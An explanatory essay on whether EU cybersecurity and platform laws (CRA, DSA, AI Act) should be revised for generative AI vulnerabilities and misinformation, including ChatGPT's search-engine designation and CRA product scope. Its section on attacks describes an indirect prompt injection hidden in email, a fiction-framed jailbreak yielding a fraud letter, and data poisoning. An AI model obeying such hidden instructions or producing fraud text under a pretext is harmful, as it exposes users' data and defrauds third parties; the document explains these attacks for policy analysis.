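# Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act and Digital Services Act need revision to cover generative AI vulnerabilities and misinformation

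## What the two laws require and what generative models add

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security duties for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online services that carry other people's content, from internet providers to social networks and search engines. Legislators drafted both before generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code on request, was in wide public use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the CRA in September 2022, and the EU published the DSA that October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CRA's final text dates from October 2024, but its article on AI covers only systems that a third law, the AI Act, classes as high-risk.

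Generative AI has since created two problems that seem to fall under these laws. People can manipulate a model into leaking data or doing things its user didn't want, which looks like the kind of security flaw the CRA is meant to reduce. Models also produce false statements, either by accident or because someone deliberately makes them do so, which looks like the misinformation the DSA requires the largest services to manage. Some scholars have therefore proposed amending both laws.

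Whether the EU should revise the two laws to cover generative AI is disputed because neither law fits generative models exactly. The CRA is written for flaws that a manufacturer can find and remove with an update, and a model's openness to manipulation may not be that kind of flaw. The DSA is written for content supplied by someone other than the service, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. Some readers of the texts see gaps that only new wording can close, while others think the existing wording is broad enough or that the AI Act covers what is missing.

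### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) was prompted by two problems, according to its recitals. Products are sold with many vulnerabilities and receive security updates inconsistently, and buyers have too little information to choose secure products. The Act allows a product to be sold only if it meets a list of essential requirements, and it makes the manufacturer responsible for compliance, as EU law has long done for toys and radio equipment. It applies to any "product with digital elements", which is roughly software or hardware together with the remote processing it needs to work.

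Most of the burden falls on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name or trademark. This includes companies that supply free apps in the course of a commercial activity. Open-source developers who make no money from their code are mostly not covered. A manufacturer that uses somebody else's component must take care that it does not compromise the security of the whole product, which is relevant to the many companies whose products run on another firm's AI.

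Annex I sets out the requirements in two parts. Part I lists thirteen properties of the product, including the absence of known exploitable vulnerabilities at release, secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and protection of data, commands and programs against manipulation that the user has not authorised. Part II requires the manufacturer to keep a machine-readable list of the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, publish information about those it has fixed, and give outsiders a way to report new ones. These duties apply after release for a support period of at least five years, or less if people will not use the product for that long.

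Annex I sets goals without prescribing a technology. The manufacturer assesses the risks, given the product's purpose and foreseeable use, then works out which of the thirteen properties apply and how to achieve them. It must justify any omission in its technical file. A connected thermostat and a password manager therefore start from the same list and end up with different safeguards. Much of the argument about AI is about interpretation because the European Union chose goals meant to outlast any particular technology, and such goals can be read broadly.

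The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the product meets the requirements, and puts the CE mark on it. For most products, the manufacturer does the assessment itself and is solely responsible for the declaration. The CE mark on these products is therefore the manufacturer's own claim, and no authority has checked the product beforehand. Stricter procedures, in which an independent body may have to examine the product, apply to "important products" such as browsers, operating systems and firewalls, and to a short list of "critical" ones such as smartcards. National market surveillance authorities check products once they are on the market. They can demand the technical file and have a product corrected, withdrawn or recalled.

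The CRA takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the security of their products. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration that an attack would work does not trigger the duty, although anyone may report such a weakness voluntarily.

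The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident. The manufacturer submits all three through a single platform to the national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide from the Irish cybersecurity agency, the maker of the final product must report even a flaw in another supplier's component, once it has confirmed that its own product is affected.

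The CRA's other rules apply from 11 December 2027, except those on the bodies that carry out independent assessments, which started in June 2026. Products already on sale by December 2027 are exempt from the design requirements unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially, but the reporting duty covers them now. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues point out in *Get Ready*, a note from the law firm Skadden, that the reporting rules do not strictly require a manufacturer to fix what it reports. That obligation starts in December 2027. For the fifteen months before then, a company must tell the authorities within a day that attackers are exploiting its product, but the CRA leaves the repair to the company's judgement and any pressure the report creates. The reporting duty is still a real change because, as Werry and colleagues note, companies had until now disclosed vulnerabilities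 mainly by choice.

The maximum fine for breaching Annex I or the manufacturer's main duties is 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds 600 million euros, as it does for the large technology companies. National authorities, and in some countries courts, impose the fines.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA, which the Council of the EU and the European Parliament adopted in 2022, builds on older liability rules. Under the DSA, a service that stores material for its users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. Governments may not require services to monitor everything that passes through them. The DSA adds duties of care to these protections, and the duties grow with the role and size of the service. They apply to services offered to people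 in the EU, wherever the company is based.

The DSA's tiers are nested. According to *Who does the DSA apply to?*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, a very large platform belongs to all four categories and must meet the duties of each.

| Tier | What it does | Examples | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary service | Transmits, temporarily caches or stores information from users | Internet providers, virtual private networks | A contact point, clear terms and conditions, yearly reports on content moderation |
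| Hosting service | Stores information at a user's request | Cloud storage | A channel for flagging illegal content, reasons for users whose content it restricts |
| Online platform | Hosts information and also spreads it to the public | Social networks, app stores, marketplaces | Complaint procedures, out-of-court dispute settlement, priority for expert "trusted flaggers", advertising transparency, no manipulative interface design |
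| Very large online platform or search engine | Reaches at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and has a Commission designation | The biggest social networks and search engines | Risk assessment, risk mitigation, independent audits, data access for researchers |

Small companies are exempt from many of these duties. Search engines are harder to classify than the table shows. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service and does not mention hosting in the definition, but Coimisiún na Meán lists the very large ones under hosting.

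Most discussion of generative AI concerns the top tier, which the Commission supervises directly. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation. By 31 August 2026 the Commission had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026).

A company in this tier must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its service at least once a year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The DSA sorts them into four groups: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must then adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective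 measures against the risks it finds. The DSA suggests several, such as changing the design of the service or testing its algorithms. It also suggests prominently marking generated or manipulated images, audio and video that could pass for real, but this suggestion does not mention text.

The DSA prescribes process throughout. It has no rule that statements online must be true, and it leaves other EU and national laws to determine what is illegal. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Digital Services Act* (2024), the rules on removal concern only illegal content, while disinformation and other lawful but harmful material come under the risk management of the very large services.

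Where it is legal to claim falsely that a vaccine causes infertility, a social network's duties under the Digital Services Act depend on how many users it has in the EU. A network with ten million users has few duties regarding the claim beyond applying its own terms of use diligently and fairly. A network with fifty million must also consider whether its recommendation system helps such claims spread and what it could reasonably do about that, with due regard to freedom of expression. No authority rules on whether the claim is true in either case.

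The maximum fine is 6% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission can impose it on very large services, and can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay in correcting a breach. National regulators supervise the smaller services. Because the duties concern process, a company risks a fine for a careless risk assessment or weak countermeasures, but a single false answer would not amount to either.

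### The AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated by its research service. It bans a few practices outright, imposes detailed requirements on high-risk uses such as recruitment or border control, and requires mainly transparency where the risk is limited. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers build into many applications. The most capable of these models carry extra duties because the Act treats them as posing "systemic risk", a phrase that has a different meaning in the DSA. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a post by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains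 that the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Since 2 December 2026, providers of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 have had to comply with the Act's transparency rule for synthetic content, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

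### How a language model writes, and why it can be wrong

The chatbots at issue run on large language models, and a language model writes by prediction. Its developers cut a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it becomes good at predicting each token from those before it. To answer a question, the finished model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In symbols, the probability of a passage of *n* tokens is

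p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of the next token given everything so far. Further training, with people or other programs scoring the model's answers, shifts these probabilities towards helpful replies and away from dangerous ones. The procedure for producing the text stays the same.

Truth affects this procedure only indirectly, through the training text. Many documents state that Paris is the capital of France, so the probable continuation is also the correct one. But someone might ask for the birthday of a town councillor whose date of birth appears nowhere in the training text. A sentence beginning "She was born on" needs a date, and grammar and style don't determine which one. If the model treats all 365 days as equally likely and picks one, it has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong, and the sentence will read as smoothly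 as the one about Paris. Researchers call such an output a hallucination.

A model can also answer "I don't know", and developers train models to do so more often. But when a test gives points for correct answers and none for admitting ignorance, guessing raises the expected score, so a model optimised on such tests learns to guess. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. This prevents many such errors because the model can base its answer on a retrieved text, but it may misread that text, and the answer then depends on the quality of the pages it finds.

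Misinformation is the general term for false or misleading content, and it includes hallucinations. It becomes disinformation only when someone spreads it with intent to deceive. A student who passes on a chatbot's invented quotation in good faith is not spreading disinformation, but a campaign that uses a model to write two hundred fake local news stories is. In the campaign's case, the model may be working exactly as its user wants.

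### How people attack a model

An ordinary program can keep commands apart from data. When a web shop looks up a customer, a properly written database query has a slot for the name, and anything typed there is treated as a name, even if it looks like a command to delete the database. A language model has no such slot. It receives the provider's rules, the user's request and any web page it is asked to summarise as one sequence of tokens. Providers put markers between the parts and train the model to give their own rules priority. This training gives good models a strong tendency to follow those rules, but cleverly worded text can overcome it. Developers can also limit the damage with safeguards outside the model, such as software that asks the user before sending an email or making a payment.

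An adversarial attack is any deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs or training data to make it behave as the attacker wants. Prompt injection, the type that exploits the missing slot most directly, makes the model treat text as an instruction even though it comes from someone who has no right to instruct it. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an order, in white letters on a white background, to forward her latest invoices to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the attacker gets the invoices without her clicking on anything. This is an *indirect* injection, because the instruction was hidden in material that the model read on her behalf.

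In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its provider has trained or told it to refuse. For example, a user asks for a message that would trick pensioners into revealing their bank details, and the model refuses. The user then says he is writing a novel in which a swindler sends such a message, and asks to see it in full. If the model writes it, he has a usable fraud letter. The victims are the people who receive it, who may never have used the model.

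In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the data a model learns from, or in the sources it consults when answering, to change its behaviour. For example, someone who wants to ruin a restaurant might publish dozens of web pages reporting a food poisoning outbreak there that never happened. A chatbot that has taken in those pages may later warn people against eating there. A security engineer would describe this as tampering with the inputs of a software product, which is a matter for the CRA, while a researcher of online manipulation would call the pages disinformation and turn to the DSA.

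## The main views on whether to revise

There are three broad views on whether the EU should revise the two laws. Some scholars want to amend both to address generative AI by name. Others think the DSA's existing wording already covers generative AI, and the European Commission has begun to act on that reading. A third group would extend neither law, because they think such rules belong in the AI Act, fear for free speech, or believe companies already have too many overlapping duties.

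### Revise both laws

*Generative AI in EU law* (2024) makes a detailed case for amending both laws. Novelli, Casolari and three colleagues, including the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, conclude that the EU is not adequately prepared for generative AI. On security, they write that the legislation "needs a critical cybersecurity patch".

Novelli and colleagues wrote while the law was still changing. Their preprint, first posted in January 2024, contained the argument about the DSA but did not discuss the CRA. They added the CRA for the published version, where they describe it as recently approved by Parliament. Parliament voted on it on 12 March 2024, according to the European Union's record of the text, seven months before the final version of the CRA. They also quote Article 28b of Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which never became law in that form.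 They treat NIS2, an EU directive on the cybersecurity of essential services, as a provisional agreement, although the EU had adopted it in December 2022. They cite both Article 8 and Article 12 of the CRA for high-risk AI, but in the final text, as listed in Prighter's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Legal Text*, Article 8 concerns critical products and Article 12 high-risk AI. Their main complaint still applies, because the final CRA has no article on generative AI.

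Novelli and colleagues accept that the CRA already covers most AI products, since an AI system placed on the EU market generally counts as a product with digital elements and so falls under Annex I. They object that the CRA requires too little beyond Annex I. Its stricter conformity procedures are for the important products listed in Annex III, which does not include AI models. On their reading, a model gets the stricter treatment only if a manufacturer builds it into a listed product, so the same model would face stricter rules inside a browser than when sold on its own. They suspect this is an accident, because the CRA's drafters aligned it with an early version of the AI Act that did not deal with generative AI.

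Supporters of adding general-purpose AI to Annex III mainly cite its place in the supply chain. Thousands of apps and products may run on a single model, as they do on an operating system, and operating systems are already in Annex III. A backdoor in the model could give attackers a way into many of those products at once.

It also costs less for a model's provider to fix a flaw than for every company using the model to work around it. Suppose a fix costs the provider €2 million, and without it 3,000 companies must each spend €20,000 on a workaround. The workarounds would cost €60 million in total, so the fix saves €58 million. It also protects the customers of companies that would never have made a workaround.

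Novelli and colleagues argue that the AI Act does not fill this gap, because it imposes cybersecurity duties only on high-risk systems, under Article 15, and on general-purpose models with systemic risk, under Article 55. It presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They consider computing power a poor measure of danger, because a model trained with a tenth or a hundredth of that amount can be just as risky, and developers keep getting similar performance out of smaller models. Since hostile states and other attackers will look for weaknesses in any widely used model, they call it "naïve at best and irresponsible" to leave the smaller ones without compulsory security measures. Parliament's Article 28b would have required appropriate cybersecurity for all such models, regardless of size, so they want to restore a duty that the final AI Act narrowed.

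Novelli and colleagues also propose linking the CRA to Article 55 of the AI Act for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's essential requirements already counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. A similar provision for the most capable models would let a provider do the security work once for both laws. Novelli and colleagues expect the change to be straightforward because the AI Act already defines and ranks these models. They suggest that the Commission could perhaps make it by delegated act, which it can use to amend parts of a law, such as an annex.

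They also want security rules to follow a model's technical exposure to attack instead of its legal risk class. The AI Act ranks systems by the danger they pose to people's rights and other legal values, so a system used in vocational training can be high-risk. How easily someone can attack it depends on how its developers built it. Novelli and colleagues list several traits that invite attack:

- the model's complexity;
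- overfitting, which means that the model has learnt the quirks of its training data too closely;
- linear behaviour, which lets many small changes to the input add up;
- training by gradients, which are calculations of how a small change in one number affects the model's errors;
- susceptibility to sequences of tokens that cause the same failure in whatever text they appear.

Linear behaviour matters because small changes to many inputs add up. If a model's output is the sum of 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by 1 or −1, an attacker who shifts every input by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the output by 100. Developers use gradients to adjust a model so that it makes fewer errors, but an attacker with access to the model can also use them to find which changes to the input will increase its errors.

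A vocational training system may have few of these traits, while a chatbot in a lower legal class has many. Novelli and colleagues therefore want implementing rules that set safeguards in proportion to a model's exposure. These could include opening a model only to trusted users or institutions, or limiting the number and kind of queries so that attacks are harder to find by trial and error.

Some think NIS2 partly covers what the CRA does not. The CRA covers remote processing only as part of a product, so a model that a company offers purely as a service may fall outside it. NIS2 applies to organisations, including cloud providers, and requires them to warn the authorities of certain incidents within 24 hours.

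Novelli and colleagues point out that the EU has no rule written for falsehoods that language models produce. The EU had a Code of Practice on Disinformation, but companies joined it voluntarily, which limited its effect. Since online platforms increasingly include language models, Novelli and colleagues think it is most feasible to extend the DSA to the models and require platforms to prevent misinformation.

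Hacker had proposed part of this in 2023, with Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer. They thought regulation should generally focus on specific high-risk uses, not the underlying model. But they wanted to extend the core of the DSA's moderation rules to large generative models, including its procedure for reporting illegal content and its trusted flaggers. Under such rules, a woman whom a chatbot keeps falsely calling a convicted thief could notify the provider, which would have to deal with her complaint.

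That procedure helps only if the output is illegal. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election may mislead thousands of voters without breaking any law. Novelli and colleagues therefore want to widen the DSA's scope and extend the content that platforms must remove to include lawful misinformation. They would also use the AI Act, or rules made under it, to guide how developers design models. Among other things, they suggest marking generated text so that software can recognise it, and training models further to make them more sensitive to facts.

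Bassini and Palumbo, in *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, propose applying the DSA to generative AI or creating a separate regime modelled on it. Providers would have to assess systemic risks and be more open about their systems. In return, they would get the same protection from liability for illegal output that hosting services have for their users' content. Bassini and Palumbo find it paradoxical that the Commission can act against the social network X for building the chatbot Grok into its service, but may have no power over a similar chatbot that stands alone. They add that this arrangement would suit small developers, who would gain the protection but have too few users to face the heaviest duties.

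### Interpret and enforce the existing laws

Supporters of this view also want the DSA to cover generative AI, but they think it can do so without amendment because it defines services by what they do. For example, its definition of a search engine allows results "in any format", which could include a written answer instead of a list of links.

In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), of the Brussels digital policy agency AWO, take the designation as confirmation that the DSA is technologically neutral, or at least that it can cover services that did not exist when it was drafted. They were more cautious in an earlier post for the London School of Economics, written after negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. There they wrote that a model answering only from fixed training data arguably did not search websites, and that Snapchat's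 chatbot fell outside the rules for platforms because it was available only in the app's private messaging section. The main change since then is that OpenAI built web search into ChatGPT, and since 2024 both the company and the Commission have treated it as subject to the general duties of search engines.

Six months before the designation, Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi set out the legal reasoning in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). They argue that the Commission should classify a service by its function because the DSA exists to control risks, and that exempting a chatbot because it writes sentences would leave the same risks unsupervised. In support, they cite the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X €120 million, in which the Commission identified the service's provider by substance rather than form.

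Their main example of such a risk is that people who read a chatbot's summary of a newspaper article rarely go on to the article itself. They cite an estimate that chatbots' click-through rates are 95.7% lower than those of traditional search. Very large services must already consider media pluralism when they assess systemic risks, so the Commission can make OpenAI examine its effect on the press without any new law.

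Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) give an even broader reading in *Between search and platform*. They classify ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform because it searches the web, stores what users type and offers customised versions of itself. They would count it as a search engine even when it answers from its training alone, since people ask it questions for the same purpose. They also cite a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law) in the AI Act, which describes how a search engine can be provided through a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer. They write that this reading closes the apparent gap in regulation.

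The Commission has also used the Digital Services Act to examine the risks of generative AI. In 2024 it asked six platforms and two search engines how they dealt with the risks that generative AI posed to elections, according to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*. It later opened formal proceedings against X over whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying the Grok chatbot at scale, according to MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok*.

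The Commission then designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* reports that it did so because ChatGPT responds to users' questions, including by searching the web. The law firm Slaughter and May's note *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* treats the decision as evidence that the Commission is willing to apply the DSA to emerging kinds of service. The Commission took all of these steps under the existing DSA.

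It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold, but many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, concludes that the designation covers only the retrieval part of ChatGPT, not the conversational part. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still fall under the rules as one of the "related systems" whose risks a very large service must also assess. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, observes that the Commission is applying fixed definitions to services that have changed considerably since legislators wrote those definitions. Supporters of enforcement can reply that regulators and courts settle such doubts case by case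 under any law, including an amended one.

Speed is another argument for using the existing text. The CRA will fully apply more than five years after the Commission proposed it, while OpenAI's new duties under the DSA begin in January 2027, four months after its designation. Auditors will then check its compliance, and approved researchers will be able to request internal data about systemic risks. Legislators could use their findings to see where the existing duties fall short before anyone rewrites them.

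However, enforcement is also slow. Schaal and colleagues estimate that DSA investigations typically take 18 to 24 months. They also worry that the Commission is exposed to pressure from the US government because it is both a political body and the sole enforcer for very large services. They suggest considering independent oversight, which would not change the DSA's scope.

A similar argument can be made for the CRA. Novelli and colleagues concede that AI systems sold in the EU are generally products with digital elements, and Annex I already requires manufacturers to protect such products against unauthorised access and manipulation. An authority could therefore ask the maker of an email assistant what it has done about instructions hidden in messages, even though the term "prompt injection" does not appear in the CRA. The design requirements apply only from December 2027, so no authority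 has yet been able to enforce them against an AI product.

### Leave both laws as they are

Some critics think the DSA is the wrong kind of law for AI that generates text. EU law limits the liability of intermediaries because they carry other people's words and have no editorial control over them. Bassini and Palumbo set out this objection at length, although they favour extending the DSA. Citing earlier work by Edwards and co-authors, they note that a chatbot's user supplies only the prompt while the provider's system composes the answer, which makes the provider look more like a publisher than a host.

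If so, treating a chatbot's provider as an intermediary could weaken the law. The provider might owe nothing to a man the chatbot falsely accused of fraud until he had complained and the provider had failed to act. Stan makes a related point about ChatGPT, that the choice of label mattered partly because being called a platform would have given OpenAI a "safe harbour", meaning protection from liability.

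Critics who reason this way think rules on how models behave belong in the AI Act. It already requires providers of the most capable models to test them against attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These providers control the training and can change the model itself, whereas a business that builds on someone else's model can often do little more than filter its output. Technical standards and codes of practice can supply the detail, and experts can revise those more easily than Parliament and the Council can revise a regulation. This division fits the legislators' choices in 2024, when they put the duties for general-purpose models in the AI Act and limited the CRA's article on AI to high-risk systems.

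Other objections concern speech. The DSA deals mainly with material that circulates in public. Before the designation, the journalist Isabelle Szczepanski warned in *ChatGPT under the DSA* (2026) that extending the law to ChatGPT could turn it into a tool for supervising private conversations. Tech Policy Press' *The Digital Services Act meets the AI Act* explains that email and private messaging already fall outside the DSA's rules for hosting services. A chatbot that talks to users one at a time on a social network would in principle fall outside the rules for the network too.

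The objection is stronger against a duty to remove lawful misinformation. If a voter asked a chatbot whether a minister lied about the budget, the provider, a trusted flagger or a regulator would have to decide whether the answer was misinformation, and would be ruling on a political dispute for millions of people. A provider that could be fined 6% of its turnover would be tempted to have its chatbot refuse such questions, and users would lose the true answers along with the false ones. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as the freedom to impart it. Legislators respected that freedom in 2022 when they confined the DSA's removal rules to illegal content.

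Businesses object on grounds of cost and duplication. Schaal and colleagues, who support designation, acknowledge that compliance is expensive. They cite estimates for a single large platform ranging from $150 million (from the research centre of the technology trade association CCIA) to €260 million a year (from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung). Large companies can bear such costs more easily than newcomers. Schaal and colleagues report that market concentration rose by 17% after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, and that one study found profits fell by 12.1% at small IT firms but by only 4.6% at large ones.

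Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the GDPR is imperfect, because the DSA's heaviest duties apply only to very large services. The comparison fits their CRA proposal better, because they want Annex III to include all general-purpose AI. A start-up with a small model would then face the same stricter procedures as OpenAI and Google.

Duties under different laws also add up. A company that offers a powerful model both as a product and through the cloud might have to report a single attack to the authorities under the CRA, NIS2 and the AI Act. A Commission study of how the DSA fits with 54 other legal acts found them mostly complementary, with some overlap in transparency, reporting and content moderation, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission could envisage a far-reaching simplification of digital legislative framework*. The same study recommends that the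 Commission actively examine how to bring AI systems within the DSA's scope, so the Commission is considering both simplifying the rules and extending them.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on what the laws already cover. If "related systems" in the DSA includes ChatGPT's chat function, a wider definition would add little to the supervision of that service, though it could still matter for chatbots that never search the web. It is unclear whether the CRA covers a model that people use only through the cloud.

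The security argument for revision also assumes that a provider can fix a model the way Microsoft patches Windows. In the example above, the provider's fix saved other companies €58 million because it removed the problem for everyone. If the fix stopped only one wording of an attack and attackers soon found another, the 3,000 companies would still need their own safeguards, and most of the saving would disappear. Stricter assessment might still be worthwhile, but its purpose would be to check how well a provider limits the damage.

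Whether the AI Act is enough depends partly on where harm arises. Bassini and Palumbo give the example of a chatbot that might encourage a user to self-harm. The model's developer can test for this and filter the output, but the design of the application determines whether the user sees a warning, whether the conversation stops and whether anyone contacts the emergency services. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply before a company builds the model into an application. Bassini and Palumbo think this leaves a gap that the DSA could close. An expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU weighs regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT under the DSA* similarly argues that the DSA would widen an investigation from the model's own risks to the ways people might use it, such as spreading illegal content.

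Regulators could address lawful falsehoods without requiring their removal. They could require a chatbot to show its sources, or to refer users with questions about voting to the electoral authority, without ruling on any particular answer. If such measures work, the case for a removal duty becomes much weaker. Otherwise, legislators will have to decide whether the reduction in false answers from a removal duty is worth the risk to free expression.

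Whether revision is justified depends on how large the harm is. The more often chatbots give false answers on important matters and people act on them, the easier it is to justify duties that cost a company hundreds of millions of euros. For attacks, a record of actual losses is more useful to legislators than a laboratory demonstration. The authorities are just beginning to collect that record, because the CRA's reporting duty is only a few months old.

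## Which generative AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The CRA regulates products, so it covers a chatbot app that a company supplies for people to install on their phones. With few exceptions, it does not cover a chatbot that people use through a website, even if millions of them do, because the software stays on the company's servers. Whether the CRA covers an assistant therefore depends far more on how the company delivers it than on how easily someone could attack the underlying model.

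The Commission explained where it draws this line in guidance published on 27 July 2026. The guidance is 84 pages long and includes 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, according to security firm Schutzwerk's article *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026). It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the CRA authoritatively. But national authorities and the independent bodies that assess products refer to the Commission's interpretation, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*.

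Commentators disagree about whether the Commission has adopted the guidance. The law firm Orrick writes that it did so on 27 July, and the risk consultancy Thomas Murray writes that publication needed no further approval. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, the Commission has approved the text only as a draft and will adopt it once all the EU language versions are ready. The title of an earlier draft from March 2026 supports this account, since it refers to approving "the content of the draft Communication". The wording is probably final either way, and a later adoption date would change little for manufacturers because the guidance cannot bind them.

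### The test for a product and its remote processing

Article 3(1) of the CRA covers remote processing only as part of a software or hardware product, so the first step is to find such a product. The product's intended or foreseeable use must also include a connection to a device or network. This requirement excludes very little AI software, because the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) count indirect connections and purely logical ones, such as a file or programming interface that two programs share.

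Under the guidance, software is a product if a company supplies it to users and it runs on their devices. For example, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that an app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application that people can reach only through a browser is not. Browser extensions are also products, but progressive web apps, which are websites that a phone can display much like an installed app, are not. The CRA covers a website only if the site supports a function of another product.

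The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) was less clear. Its explanation of when a company places software on the market mentioned making it available "for download or remote access", which a lawyer could have read as covering web chatbots. The final version rules out that reading. It also fits Article 3 better, because legislators would have had no reason to add remote processing to the definition if software on a server were already a product.

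The second step is to decide which remote processing belongs to the product. Article 3(2) sets three conditions:

- the processing happens at a distance;
- without it, the product could not perform one of its functions;
- the manufacturer designed and developed the software, or had this done under its responsibility.

The second condition is broad because it refers to any function, including minor ones. The draft lists logging in, synchronising files and receiving updates. In another of its examples, the remote processing behind a light bulb's app counts even though people can also switch the bulb on by hand. Analysing usage data purely for statistics does not count, because the product loses no function if the analysis stops.

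The third condition concerns who created the software, regardless of who runs it. A manufacturer's own program is part of its product even when it runs on servers rented from a cloud company. A contractor's software also qualifies if the contractor builds it solely for the manufacturer and to the manufacturer's specifications. The draft describes this as technology that the manufacturer owns and does not merely license. Licensing an existing service is not enough, even if the supplier has modified the service slightly.

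If a product needs remote processing that another company developed for general sale, the manufacturer must treat the service much like a bought-in component. It must assess the risks, build safeguards into its own product and carry out due diligence on the supplier. If the product does not need the processing, the manufacturer only has to consider whether the connection creates a risk.

Recitals 11 and 12 explain this boundary. Recital 11 states that manufacturers should secure the whole product, wherever it processes data, but that the CRA does not regulate the security of their networks in general. The draft therefore leaves out payroll systems and the systems developers use to build and test software. Recital 12 leaves standalone cloud services to the NIS2 Directive.

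### One assistant in five forms

Suppose a company called Ostra has trained a language model and used it to build an assistant that answers questions and can read the user's email. The table shows how the CRA would apply to five ways of supplying it.

| How people get the assistant | Manufacturer under the CRA | Is the model inside the product? | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostra's website | None | There is no product | None under the CRA |
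| Ostra's phone app | Ostra | Probably, as remote processing | Annex I for the app and the model, with self-assessment |
| Another firm's app that calls the model | The other firm | No, but it counts much like a component | Annex I for the app, due diligence on Ostra's service |
| Ostra's browser with a built-in agent | Ostra | Probably, as remote processing | Annex I, with the procedures for important products |
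| Downloadable weights | Ostra, if it places them on the market | The model is most or all of the product | Full duties, lighter ones or none, depending on the licence and how Ostra earns money |

People can use Ostra's website without installing anything, so Ostra has no CRA duties for it, even if ten million Europeans let it read their email. The user's browser is a product, but another manufacturer makes it. The CRA could still cover parts of the website. The Commission gives the example of a portal that issues the credentials a product needs to operate, so if the phone app sends people to Ostra's website to log in, the login system is part of the app.

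#### Ostra's phone app

Ostra is the manufacturer of the phone app, even if the app is free. The model on Ostra's servers writes the answers, and the app may do little more than display them. Ostra developed the model itself, and the app could not do its main job without it. The model therefore seems to meet all three conditions.

Ostra could object by citing one of the Commission's examples. In it, a bank's app sends a payment request to an interface on the bank's servers, and the interface passes it to a ledger that records the transaction. The draft counts the interface as part of the app but excludes the ledger, because the ledger neither interacts directly with the app nor supports one of its functions. Ostra could argue that its model, like the ledger, sits behind an interface and never communicates directly with the phone.

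But another of the Commission's examples is an industrial robot that sends camera images to its manufacturer's cloud service. The service calculates where a part is and sends back commands to pick it up, and the Commission counts the service as part of the robot. A chat app's model does similar work, because it takes the user's input and computes the output the app exists to deliver. The robot seems the closer comparison, so the model is probably part of the product. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the final guidance also uses a banking app and an industrial robot as examples.

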